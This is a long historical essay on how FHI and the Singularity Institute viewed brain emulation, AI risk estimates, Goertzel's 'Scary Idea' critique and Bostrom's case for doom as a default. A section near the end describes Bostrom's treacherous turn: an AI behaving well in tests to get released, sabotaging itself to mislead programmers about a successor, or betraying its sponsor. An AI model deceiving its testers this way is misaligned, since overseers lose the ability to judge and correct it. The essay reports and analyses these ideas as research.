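Bostrom's prediction that wages would fall to the cost of running a machine applies most directly to brain emulations, which could do any desk job that their originals could do. Whether emulations compete with people for work depends partly on whether they arrive before AI that people design from scratch. Forecasting which will come first is separate from judging which order would be safer, since someone might expect designed AI to come first and still prefer that emulations did.

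Many people believe that FHI expected brain emulations first and the Singularity Institute expected designed AI first. They believe this because FHI published the standard technical report on brain emulation, while Yudkowsky wrote mainly about programs that improve their own code.

### The Oxford roadmap

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, set out what it would take to copy a particular human brain into software. Guests at the workshop behind the report included neuroscientists, experts on brain scanning and Hanson. The workshop avoided economics, ethics and the philosophy of mind, so the report has little on whether emulations would be good for the world.

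An emulation, in their sense, has to reproduce the causes at work inside a brain as well as the resulting behaviour. They aimed at a program that keeps most of one person's memories and skills. They did not try to settle whether it would be conscious or the same person.

Their central claim is that nobody would need to understand how a brain thinks. A programmer can run an old computer game on a new machine by imitating the old machine's chip, without knowing how the game works. In the same way, the builders of an emulation would need a complete list of the brain's parts and the rules by which those parts change from moment to moment. They would need three main abilities:

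1. **Scanning.** A machine cuts a preserved brain into thin slices and images all of them, at a resolution of about 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres.
2. **Translation.** Software corrects the images, traces each nerve cell, identifies the cell types and connections, and estimates how each part behaves.
3. **Simulation.** A computer runs the resulting model, along with a simulated body and surroundings for it to live in.

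Sandberg and Bostrom wrote that whole brain emulation is feasible only if the brain has a level of detail below which the builders can ignore what happens. Computers have such a level, because an emulator of an old chip needs to track only its logical operations, not its electric currents. Nobody knew whether brains have one, or where it would be.

"Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap" (2008) lists eleven possible levels of detail for an emulation, from a few large modules at level 1 to quantum interactions at level 11. Finer models need more computing power but less understanding of how the brain works. In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought that levels 4 to 6 would be enough. Two hoped that a coarser level would do, and two thought that parts of the first emulations might need level 8 or 9.

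| Level | What the model tracks | Calculations per second | Earliest year for $1 million | Earliest year for $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Nerve cells, their connections and their firing | 10^18 | 2019–2042 | 2008–2023 |
| 5 | Also the voltages and currents in each part of a cell | 10^22 | 2033–2068 | 2022–2049 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of chemicals in each part | 10^25 | 2044–2087 | 2033–2068 |

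The figure for level 5 is based on dividing the brain's cells into 10^15 compartments, each needing about 1,000 calculations per step, with 10,000 steps per second. The earlier year in each pair is based on computing power per dollar rising tenfold every 3.7 years, as it had for supercomputers. The later year is based on a tenfold rise every 6.4 years, as for ordinary computers. The American supercomputer Frontier reached 10^18 calculations per second in 2022 and cost about $600 million, which fits the slower trend.

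Sandberg and Bostrom concluded that if level 5 was enough, human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century, and emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. These dates are for when the hardware would be affordable. The table has no dates for scanning or translation, which they said were the hardest technologies to forecast because few people were working on them.

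They said other AI might overtake emulation, and did not argue that emulation would arrive first. They expected the two to affect each other, since success in simulating small circuits of the brain could help people build AI, and a powerful AI could speed up neuroscience. They did think progress towards emulation was easier to measure, because AI researchers had no clear way to tell how far they still had to go. This makes emulation easier to forecast, but not more likely to come first.

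### Hanson's emulation economy

Hanson took the strongest emulation-first position. His article "If Uploads Come First" appeared in 1994 in *Extropy*, the Extropians' magazine ("upload" is an older word for an emulation). Most of the article is about what would follow if people learned to copy minds before they learned to design them.

What follows is mostly the cheap copying and falling wages that Bostrom later described. Hanson also considered how the copies might feel about being deleted. If what matters to people is that a mind like theirs carries on, losing a day-old copy is no worse than waking up with no memory of last night's party.

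Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, most of them copies of perhaps a thousand unusually productive people.

He also gave a reason for expecting emulations first. He had asked experienced AI researchers how far their own specialities had moved towards human ability in the previous 20 years, and a typical answer was 5 to 10% of the way. At that pace, covering the full distance would take two to four centuries, far longer than the roadmap's estimate for emulation. The argument depends on the pace staying the same, and AI has since advanced much faster than those answers implied.

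His scenario has an advantage over most writing about superintelligence, though. Emulations would begin with human motives, so an economist can say something about how they would trade, work and compete. That advantage would shrink as owners altered the emulations.

### Why AI might overtake emulation

In chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged that designed AI would plausibly be the first route to reach superintelligence, although nobody could say how long it would take. He thought there was a strong case that brain emulation would eventually work, because it needs better instruments and computers but no new theory, and he gave it some chance of being quicker. But even if emulation research advanced quickly, he thought it fairly likely that AI would still come first because of neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying any person's mind.

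In *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), Katja Grace and her readers discussed whether emulation would come as a shock. Grace compared emulation to picking a lock. If an advanced civilisation kept its nanotechnology in a locked box nearby, people might improve their lock-picking for years without getting anything, and then get all the nanotechnology at once. Copying a brain would similarly take a finished technology from nature.

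The researcher Paul Christiano agreed that a working emulation could bring a sudden jump, but pointed out that people can also learn from a brain piece by piece, and that each piece might improve ordinary AI before anyone had a complete and affordable emulation. He thought this made emulation itself somewhat unlikely. Emulation would come first mainly if scanning and computing improved a great deal while the understanding of brains stayed poor.

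The roadmap makes a similar point about warning. If computing power arrives last, people will see emulations of worms, mice and monkeys first and will have time to prepare. If translation arrives last, the hardware will already be cheap, and the step from simple animals to people could be quick.

*Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey in which Bostrom and Vincent Müller asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence, allowing several answers. None of the respondents from the hundred most cited authors in AI chose whole brain emulation, but 46% of respondents who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence did.

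Estimates made since 2008 have not moved the expected date of emulation closer. *Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?*, an introductory article, gives 2064 as Sandberg's median date. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report on mapping the 70 million nerve cells of a mouse brain. Imaging would cost $200–300 million and occupy 20 electron microscopes for about five years. Checking the software's tracing by hand would cost a further $7–21 billion. Sandberg and Bostrom estimate that a mouse brain has 0.1% as many connections as a human brain. If costs rose in proportion, a human map would cost $200–300 billion to image and at least $7 trillion to check. Better software would greatly reduce the cost of checking, but the need for so much of it shows that turning scans into a model of the brain was still far from automatic.

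### Whether emulations would be safer

The most hopeful remarks about emulation came from the Singularity Institute. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported an informal poll of a workshop at the institute's 2009 Summit. The vast majority of participants believed emulation would allow a safer transition to general AI. They had chosen to attend the workshop, so the poll is weak evidence of what experts in general believed.

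In 2011, Anna Salamon of the Singularity Institute gave a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, which MIRI (2014) later described as joint work with Shulman. She suggested several ways emulations could help. People already know a lot about human psychology, so they could choose whom to copy and design institutions to give the copies good incentives. Emulations could also run fast and in large numbers, which would make it easier for them to monitor less humanlike AI later. But she saw emulation only as a possible help in building safe AI, not as a stable place to stop.

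Bostrom examined the case in chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, which Grace's group summarised in *Superintelligence 27*. He considered three supposed benefits and found a difficulty with each:

- People understand how human minds perform. They would know much less about an emulation that somebody had modified, and designers could build an AI specifically to be understood.
- Emulations would inherit human values. A crude copy might do useful work without inheriting them fully, and human nature is not an obviously good model anyway.
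- Takeoff might be slower. That would give people more time to keep control, but it would also make a multipolar outcome more likely, which Bostrom thought bad.

Grace noted that even the slower takeoff was uncertain, because copying a brain was one of the few technologies that might plausibly arrive in a single jump. Bostrom still thought emulation would probably be a less dangerous first step than AI.

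### Shulman's superorganisms

The main danger in that step would come from groups of self-sacrificing copies. Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010) compared these groups to ant colonies and explained why they would do best in competition.

Working only from rested copies might multiply such a group's output several times on tasks shorter than about an hour. The group could also experiment on itself by teaching a million copies by different methods, keeping the best, deleting the rest, and repeating the process with the winners. Emulations that valued their own survival would refuse to take part. If wages in a competitive market barely cover the rent on hardware, even a modest advantage lets one group outbid all the others for the hardware they need to stay alive.

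Shulman thought it would be easy enough to find people who would agree to this. In a 2009 survey, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives if a machine destroys their body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Others might accept deletion as soldiers accept the risk of death, if another copy would continue their work.

His most striking example is a war between two powers, one made up of superorganisms and the other of individuals who care about themselves. Either side could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of its own population. For the individuals, attacking means a 90% chance of death. A superorganism loses copies that it can replace once it has built new hardware, so it has much less reason to hold back. The example assumes that the superorganism's saved copies and factories survive the retaliation, though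 a determined enemy would try to destroy them.

Emulations' readiness to be deleted could also help keep the peace. Two governments that distrust each other could send joint inspection teams into both countries. Each team would include copies loyal to each side, and any member could raise the alarm. The inspectors would be regularly reset to a saved state so they could not carry home military secrets. Enough treaties of this kind would create a singleton. Because that singleton might have bad values, Shulman advised shaping the character of the earliest emulations through careful selection and testing.

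Hanson was not persuaded by Shulman's paper. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, he treated it as another argument for the Singularity Institute's belief that a single powerful mind would soon rule the world. His own emulation economy also contained large groups of copies, but he expected them to compete and trade much as families and firms do. Shulman's conclusion requires very strong competition and groups that can keep their members' values from drifting for a long time. Shulman gave a plausible way to prevent this drift, which was to delete each copy before it had time to change.

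### One dangerous transition or two

Even if emulations came first, AI would still be dangerous if somebody later designed one that surpassed them. Bostrom therefore compared the risks of each sequence as a whole. If AI comes first and goes well, the world goes through one dangerous transition, because a well-designed superintelligence could manage the later arrival of emulations. If emulations come first, the world has to survive their arrival and then the arrival of AI. Bostrom had made the same argument about nanotechnology in 2003, when he wrote that getting superintelligence first might let people avoid the risks of nanotechnology, while getting nanotechnology first would mean facing the risks of both.

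Let a be the chance of disaster if AI comes first, e the chance of disaster when emulations arrive, and b the chance of disaster when AI arrives in a world that already has emulations. The combined risk of the emulation-first path is

e + (1 − e) × b

because AI can only cause a disaster if the world has survived the emulations. Suppose that a is 40%, e is 15% and b is 30%. Emulations have then made the transition to AI a quarter less dangerous, but the combined risk is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.30 = 40.5%, slightly worse than going straight to AI. If b is 20%, the total is 32% and emulations are worth having first.

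The next table keeps e at 15% and shows how much emulations would have to reduce the risk from AI to offset their own risk. All the numbers are invented for illustration.

| Risk if AI comes first (a) | Emulations help only if b is below | Required reduction in the risk from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | 71% |
| 40% | 29% | 26% |
| 90% | 88% | 2% |

Someone who thinks AI will almost certainly end in disaster has very little to lose by trying emulations first. Bostrom also concludes that promoting emulation makes more sense for people who are pessimistic about solving the problem of controlling AI in time.

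Bostrom gave several reasons why b might be lower than a. Emulations would already be fast and numerous, so a new AI would have a smaller lead over them. People or emulations trying to control the AI would be closer to it in ability, especially if some emulations were cleverer than any human. The group that led in emulation technology might also extend its lead and then develop AI without rivals hurrying it. He thought emulation probably lowered the risk from the first transition, but that the total was unclear once he added the second.

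### Research that helps the wrong machine

Anyone who concluded that emulations should come first would still have to decide whether to fund the research. Funding it might instead produce neuromorphic AI, which could lack both the human values of a copied person and the clear design of an AI that engineers understood.

Suppose again that the risk is 40% if AI comes first and 32% if emulations do, and that neuromorphic AI carries a risk of 60%. If the research is equally likely to lead to emulations or neuromorphic AI, the overall risk is 46%, so funding it raises the risk. Funding lowers the risk only if the chance of neuromorphic AI is below two in seven, or about 29%. Christiano's argument suggests that the chance is a good deal higher.

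The Singularity Institute had considered this problem before Bostrom's book came out. Salamon and Muehlhauser reported briefly on a two-day workshop after the 2011 Summit, where the discussion leaned against speeding up emulation research in general because of where it might lead. In *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, a *LessWrong* discussion of the report, one reader accepted that this need not rule out speeding up particular topics within emulation. The institute already took that approach to AI, where it wanted faster progress on decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The same reader had mostly stopped working on decision theory, fearing that it helped unfriendly AI as much as Friendly AI.

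Yudkowsky had set out the general approach in his 2008 chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". He argued that stopping a technology requires nearly everybody to cooperate, whereas a small group can speed one up, so people should ask which technologies they would prefer to have earlier and which later. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also recommended ways to improve the odds of a controlled intelligence explosion over an uncontrolled one.

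In the chapter, Yudkowsky warned that faster computers make it easier to build an AI by brute force, without understanding it, but do nothing to make the AI Friendly. Bostrom agreed in 2014 that cheaper hardware was probably bad for this reason. This matters for the roadmap because emulation at level 5 needs extremely cheap hardware, and once hardware is that cheap, careless AI projects will be able to afford it too.

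### Oxford and California compared

Bostrom at FHI and Yudkowsky at the Singularity Institute both expected AI to arrive before brain emulation. Hanson was the one who expected emulations first, and he was connected to FHI only as a research associate. Sandberg worked on emulation for longer than anybody else at either institute, but *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap*, which he wrote with Bostrom, estimated when emulation might be possible without claiming that it would come before AI.

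Some of the case that it would be safer for emulations to come first was made at the Singularity Institute. Salamon and Shulman argued in 2011 that emulations might help people build safe AI, and Yudkowsky had already treated them as a useful fallback if AI improved slowly. People at both institutes also had doubts. Salamon thought that emulation would lead to AI, and the workshop report warned about the research. Bostrom combined these two worries with the point that the risks of successive transitions add up.

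The institutes also exchanged the arguments directly. In *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, an Oxford seminar talk he gave while the Singularity Institute was supporting him, Shulman presented his argument about superorganisms and extended it from emulations to related programs of any kind. FHI, unlike the Singularity Institute, had a detailed technical study of whether anyone could build an emulation. Shulman took the date he needed for his paper from this study, the roadmap.

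## How likely each side thought disaster was

Whether it was worth trying emulations first depended on how dangerous AI would be without them. FHI's researchers published percentages for disaster, while the Singularity Institute's staff mostly described the risk in words. Much of the apparently large gap between FHI's modest figures and the institute's grim language arises because the two groups were answering different questions.

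### Bostrom's floor of 25%

The earliest figure comes from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002), published three years before he founded FHI. His subjective opinion was that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25%, and that the best estimate might be considerably higher. He gave no time frame, though he expected the greatest risks of the next couple of centuries to come from advanced technology.

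The figure covers every cause, not only AI. Bostrom listed the causes of sudden extinction in rough order of probability and put badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the shutdown of a computer simulation in which we might be living. His example of bad programming was a machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns the solar system into a calculating device, and kills the person who asked.

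The paper also includes AI among the causes of disasters in which an advanced civilisation survives but loses almost all its potential. A flawed superintelligence might take over and pursue a worthless goal, or a small group might use a superintelligence to impose its own values for ever. Bostrom thought such disasters also had a substantial probability. He did not say how much of the 25% he assigned to AI, so the paper gives no separate estimate of AI risk.

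Bostrom used "probability" to mean how strongly people should believe something given what they know. Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. That was physically impossible, but Bostrom counted the test as an existential risk because nobody was sure of it at the time. He did not calculate the 25% from data, and he wrote that even at 1% the subject would deserve very serious attention because so much was at stake.

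### The conference survey of 2008

FHI held a conference on global catastrophic risks in Oxford from 17 to 20 July 2008. Participants received an informal questionnaire asking for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) reported the median answers in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*.

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Human extinction |
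|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Nanotechnology weapons | 25% | 10% | 5% |
| All wars | 98% | 30% | 4% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |
| All causes together | Not asked | Not asked | 19% |

The respondents thought a natural pandemic was six times as likely as AI to kill a million people, but a hundred times less likely to kill everyone. For AI, the median chance of a billion deaths was the same as the median chance of extinction. Medians of separate answers can't be combined exactly, but the typical respondent seems to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would kill everyone.

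Sandberg and Bostrom did not say how many people answered their survey. They left out blank replies, but some people may have left a box blank to mean zero, which would make the medians too high. They also warned about optimism, pessimism and other biases. People who attend a conference on global catastrophe are unlikely to be typical of experts in general. Since Yudkowsky spoke there, the replies may also include some from the Singularity Institute's side.

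Bostrom wrote in *Existential Risk* (2013) that people who had examined the question typically put the total existential risk for this century at 10–20%. A footnote cited the 2008 median and the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. The Stern Review assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or 9.5% over a century, but this was an input to an economic calculation rather than a forecast. The 10–20% range is below the minimum Bostrom gave in 2002, but the two do not conflict because the earlier figure did not cover a fixed period.

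### Asking AI researchers

Vincent Müller and Bostrom ran a more careful survey in 2012 and 2013, in which they also asked about brain emulation. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31%) replied. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom 2016) reports the full results, which Bostrom had already used in *Superintelligence*.

They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which they defined as a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. Respondents had to assume that such a machine would exist at some point, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". The table shows the mean answers.

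| Group | Replies | Extremely good | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 2011 | 43 of 88 | 17% | 17% | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence, 2012 | 72 of 111 | 28% | 12% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 31% | 13% | 6% |
| 100 most cited authors in AI | 29 of 100 | 20% | 13% | 8% |
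| All | 170 of 549 | 24% | 13% | 18% |

The overall 18% depends heavily on who replied. People at the conferences on general AI, which FHI hosted in Oxford, gave 42% of the answers and were the most worried. If each group counted equally, the figure would be 14%. The two groups of mainly technical researchers gave 6% and 8%.

A mean can also be far from most people's answers. If four people answer 5% and a fifth answers 70%, the mean is 18%. Müller and Bostrom gave medians for their questions about dates but only means for this one.

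Müller and Bostrom knew that people who thought the whole subject was confused might not reply to their questionnaire. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had given a keynote at the 2011 conference, refused and called it biased. Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 people who had not answered, and three responded. Those three expected high-level machine intelligence somewhat earlier than the average in their groups, but they are too few to show anything.

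Although the survey came from Oxford, the 18% reflects its respondents' answers, not FHI's own estimate. Müller and Bostrom said they aimed to gauge opinion, not to produce a well-founded prediction.

### What the Singularity Institute's staff said

Yudkowsky gave his reason for avoiding percentages in "When (Not) to Use Probabilities", a 2008 post on *Overcoming Bias*. He advised people in most cases not to turn a vague feeling into something that looks like a numerical probability. He thought the exercise could expose inconsistencies in someone's beliefs, but he did not want people to invent a number, do arithmetic with it and then trust the result more than the original feeling.

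Yudkowsky's chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008) describes how AI could cause a disaster, without estimating the odds. He argued that an AI could destroy people without hating them, because they are made of atoms it could use for something else. He thought the greatest danger was that people would conclude too early that they understood AI.

The closest thing to a numerical estimate of the chance of disaster from Yudkowsky is the "above 10%" that Hanson attributed to him in their debate. That figure is the probability of a sudden local takeoff, which might end well or badly, and it could mean 11% or 95%.

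Muehlhauser and Salamon also used words rather than numbers in their 2012 chapter on the intelligence explosion. They argued that there was a substantial chance of human-level AI before 2100 and a good chance that vastly superhuman AI would follow, and that an uncontrolled explosion could destroy everything people value. The chance that human-level AI arrives before 2100 and vastly superhuman AI follows is 25% if "substantial" and "good" both mean 50%, and 64% if both mean 80%. "Could" doesn't indicate how likely the destruction is.

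Muehlhauser was just as reluctant to predict dates. In 2013 he wrote that nobody could be confident either that AI would arrive within 30 years or that it would take more than 100.

### The Uncertain Future

The Singularity Institute built The Uncertain Future, a web application that asked users for their own probabilities. Rayhawk, Salamon and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Changing the Frame of AI Futurism*. On its front page, *Visualizing "The Future According to You"*, its makers complained that most futurism consists of a single, specific story, although hardly anyone knows enough to tell one.

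Users drew a probability distribution for each of several questions, including how long Moore's law would continue, how much computing power it would take to model a brain, how likely nuclear war or another great disruption was, and whether enhanced human intelligence would speed up science. The program showed experts' opinions beside each question, so a user who knew nothing about nuclear war could use theirs. It then used a model of which factors affect which others to combine the answers into a distribution of dates for human-level AI.

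The designers wanted to stop people from mistaking their favourite scenario for the likely one. A scenario with four stages, each 70% likely given the stages before it, has only a 24% chance of coming true. Rayhawk and colleagues found that many users gave most of their probability to something other than their main scenario. Two people who disagreed about AI could also use the tool to find which of their beliefs caused the disagreement.

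The program did not cover how likely AI's builders were to make it safe, or what would happen if they failed. The Singularity Institute had therefore worked out how to put numbers on when AI would arrive, about which its staff claimed little certainty, but not on the likelihood of disaster, where Yudkowsky differed most from other researchers.

### Why the figures do not compare

*An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, a later review, covers methods from opinion polls to simple models, each with its own limits. Nearly all the pre-2015 figures for AI are opinions, and they are about different things.

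| Figure | Event | Deadline | Assumes advanced AI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom 2002: at least 25% | Existential disaster from any cause | None | No |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: 19% | Extinction from any cause | 2100 | No |
| Sandberg and Bostrom: 5% | Extinction by superintelligent AI | 2100 | No |
| Müller and Bostrom: 18% | Existential catastrophe | None | Yes |

Existential disasters include more than extinction. If a machine kept a few thousand people alive in a zoo forever, that would be an existential disaster but not extinction, so someone who expected it could still give a low probability in answer to the 2008 question about extinction.

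The more important difference is between the risk by a certain date and the risk if somebody builds a superintelligence without solving the problem of controlling it. Three probabilities connect them:

- p, the chance that somebody builds a superintelligence by 2100;
- u, the chance that its builders have no working solution if they do;
- d, the chance that it kills everyone by 2100 in that case.

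If a superintelligence with a working solution is harmless, the risk of extinction from AI before 2100 is p × u × d. People with very different views can get the same answer. The figures below are invented.

| | Builds by 2100 (p) | No working solution (u) | Extinction in that case (d) | Risk by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 50% | 50% | 20% | 5% |
| Person B | 25% | 25% | 80% | 5% |
| Person C | 10% | 50% | 100% | 5% |

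All three could have given the median answer in 2008. Person A thinks humanity would probably survive an uncontrolled superintelligence, while Person C is certain that it would kill everyone, a view that fits the Singularity Institute's most alarming pages.

Two people may also both set d at 90% and still disagree widely about the risk by 2100. If one thinks that superintelligence is 90% likely by then and that its builders have an 80% chance of lacking a solution, their estimate of the risk is about 65%. If the other puts both of these probabilities at 10%, their estimate is 0.9%.

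The Singularity Institute's argument was mainly about d, since it described what happens if people build a superintelligence without a theory of Friendly AI. The conference survey measured the whole product. Müller and Bostrom's 18% comes closest to u × d, because it assumes the machine exists but leaves open whether its builders control it. Their median respondent gave the machine a 90% chance of existing by 2075. Multiplying 90% by 18% gives about 16%, roughly three times the 5% from the conference, but the catastrophes included in the 16% could happen after 2100 and need not kill everyone.

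The institutes may still have disagreed, but comparing FHI's 5% figure with a statement that uncontrolled AI would probably kill everyone doesn't show that they did.

### Goertzel's "Scary Idea"

The best-known attempt to state the institute's view as a probability came from Ben Goertzel, who rejected that view. He published "The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)" on his blog in 2010, just after giving up the title of director of research. The IEET, a think tank concerned with the ethics of new technology, also published it.

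Ben Goertzel wrote the post because supporters of the Singularity Institute had filled the comments on his previous post, about his OpenCog project. Several told him that building general AI without a proof of its Friendliness was practically equivalent to killing everyone, and that they hoped he would fail. He thought the most extreme commenter probably wasn't directly connected with the institute.

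Goertzel defined the Scary Idea as the claim that progress towards advanced general AI, without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" or something like it, is "highly likely" to bring about an involuntary end for the human race. He admitted that different people worded it differently. He had read or skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and found no clear argument for it, so he put one together himself from four premises:

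1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could soon drift into having no respect for them.
3. Once an AI reaches a certain level, a hard takeoff, in which it rapidly improves itself beyond human control, is fairly likely.
4. Unless it starts from a provably Friendly design, a hard takeoff will probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

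Goertzel thought the conclusion made sense if one accepted the premises. He found the first reasonably plausible, though he suspected that great intelligence might bring a sense of connection with other beings. He doubted the second because human values have changed constantly and survived. He thought a hard takeoff was possible only after a machine had very obviously shown the general intelligence of a highly intelligent human, and he expected fairly gradual progress to that point. He had no strong opinion about the fourth premise and thought people would learn the answer by experimenting with early systems.

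Ben Goertzel's main complaint was that showing something frightening to be possible is very different from showing it to be likely. If each of the four premises has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 41%. For that chance to exceed 80%, each premise would need to be about 95% likely, and nobody had offered evidence that strong. But this supports him only in part, because even a 41% chance of extinction would be an excellent reason to stop work on his OpenCog project.

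He also doubted that anyone could prove an AI safe. A proof about a physical machine relies on current physics, which scientists continue to revise. Nobody had defined "safety" or "Friendliness" as a goal precisely enough for a proof. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to be practical.

Goertzel instead proposed building artificial toddlers, robot maids and helpers for scientists, studying how they behaved, and developing a theory of AI ethics from the results. People could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" that would watch over the human race. He was more worried that malicious people would misuse early systems, and he thought delay would itself cause deaths, since advanced AI could cure diseases.

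### The replies

A reader turned the essay into a discussion article on *LessWrong*. Muehlhauser and Goertzel later debated the subject in a dialogue they published in 2012, but neither persuaded the other.

Muehlhauser returned to the word "provably" in a 2013 post on MIRI's blog, "Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness". Cryptographers have proved systems secure and then seen attackers break them in ways the proofs did not cover. Muehlhauser accepted that proofs about AI would have the same weakness, but wanted them because they can make a design more reliable. On this point he and Goertzel were closer than the essay suggests. If the institute asked only for the most reliable design that people could achieve, Goertzel's objections about physics do not apply.

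The institute also supplied some of the arguments that Goertzel had found missing. Muehlhauser and Salamon's chapter set out the case for an intelligence explosion step by step, and Yudkowsky's 2013 report listed the evidence that would make a rapid one more or less likely. Neither shows that extinction is highly likely, and Yudkowsky's report does not settle the third premise.

Goertzel also listed Hanson, Bostrom and Ray Kurzweil as knowledgeable people who did not accept the Scary Idea. He was right about Hanson but cited no source for Bostrom's view. Bostrom published a chapter on the same question four years later.

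### "Is the Default Outcome Doom?"

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses to argue that the first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage, "could easily" have final goals unlike those of humans, and would probably have reasons to acquire resources without limit. People are made of useful matter and need many other resources to live, so such a machine could have both the power and the motive to wipe them out.

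Betz (2017), in *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, reconstructed Bostrom's argument premise by premise. He took Bostrom's thesis to be that an explosion in machine intelligence is a serious possibility and that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of it.

Bostrom then argued that testing an AI in a confined setting before releasing it could wrongly reassure sensible people. The AI might make a "treacherous turn", cooperating while it is weak and attacking when it is strong enough to win. Good behaviour during the tests is useful to an AI whether its goals are good or bad, because release would help it pursue them.

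*Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines* reprints Bostrom's story about how a good safety record could mislead AI researchers. Driverless trucks and military drones cause some fatal accidents, people demand smarter systems, and the smarter systems have fewer accidents. Everyone concludes that the smarter an AI is, the safer it is. When researchers test a general AI, its behaviour improves as its intelligence grows, and the people who predicted disaster have been wrong for years, so the researchers release it. Bostrom's point is that the lesson could be true of weak machines and false of strong ones, and people could not tell from the record where it stops being true.

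Even an AI that doesn't try to survive its tests might mislead its programmers. If it expects them to replace it with a new design that has similar goals, it might malfunction in a way that gives them false confidence in the next machine. An AI could also betray its project's sponsor without planning to from the beginning. If it aims to make the sponsor happy, it may give good advice and earn money for years, until it is clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better.

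A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this weakens testing. Suppose a new AI has a 50% chance of being safe, a 25% chance of being dangerous but bad at hiding it, and a 25% chance of being dangerous and good at hiding it. Safe AIs and good hiders always pass a test, and bad hiders pass one time in ten. One pass lowers the chance that the AI is dangerous from 50% to about 35%. Further passes can bring it close to a third but never below, because good hiders pass every test.

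Goertzel's plan to learn from artificial toddlers is vulnerable to what Bostrom calls the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and turns against people once it is strong. The toddlers would teach researchers about machines too weak to deceive them. But Bostrom's claim is also hard to test, because no amount of good behaviour counts strongly against it. Someone who starts out thinking clever deception is unlikely will still think so afterwards, and Bostrom's chapter gives no method for choosing the starting probability.

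The other reassurance is that programmers would give the AI harmless goals. Bostrom replied that goals can sound harmless and still be dangerous. An AI told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into smiles. One told to make exactly a million paperclips might never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, and could keep using resources to check. These examples assume that the AI pursues its goal literally and without limit, an assumption Karnofsky had questioned in his argument for tool AI.

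### "Plausible" and "highly likely"

Bostrom's chapter covers much of the same material as the four premises that Goertzel had listed. The orthogonality thesis plays the same role as the first premise. His smile and paperclip examples illustrate the second, since a small error in a goal ruins the result. His earlier chapters argue for the third. For the fourth, he argued that neither testing nor good intentions would reliably prevent disaster.

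His conclusion is weaker, however. "Highly likely" means a probability well above one half, but a plausible outcome could have a probability of 20%. He also hedged the three claims with "may", "could easily" and "would likely", and the chapter's title is a question. He gave no percentage, so readers cannot tell how far his view was from the idea that Goertzel described.

The two claims also depend on different conditions. As Goertzel stated it, the Scary Idea was that disaster is highly likely unless the designers have something close to a proof of safety. Bostrom's "default" is what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent disaster, and he spent much of the rest of the book on possible efforts. He could consistently think that a careful project had a good chance of success without such a proof, but someone who held the Scary Idea could not.

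Goertzel was therefore right that Bostrom's published position was milder than the Scary Idea, but the two differed in how strong their conclusions were and in what would prevent disaster. Bostrom accepted the mechanism, and a supporter of the Singularity Institute could have used his chapter as the clear argument Goertzel had asked for. MIRI's later wording is closer to Goertzel's version. *The Problem* describes extinction as the default outcome unless governments halt AI development, without the qualifier "plausible".

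## Academic publication and public outreach

Bostrom made his case about AI disaster in a book from Oxford University Press, while the Singularity Institute had made much of its own case in blog posts. FHI also addressed the public, and up to 2010 its staff appeared in the press and on television far more often than the Singularity Institute's did.

### Two small budgets

Both institutes had very small staffs. The Singularity Institute paid salaries to three people in 2008 and 2009. FHI's research staff consisted only of Bostrom and Sandberg for half of the two years before its 2010 achievement report, because one colleague was on maternity leave and another had just arrived.

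The Singularity Institute's income is on the public record because American charities file tax returns. It took in $426,000 in 2008 and $628,000 in 2009. The writer of *SIAI—An Examination* (2011), a *LessWrong* post about those returns, had expected to find many small donors but found a few large ones. In 2007 Peter Thiel and two others gave $323,000 between them. (SIAI stands for Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.)

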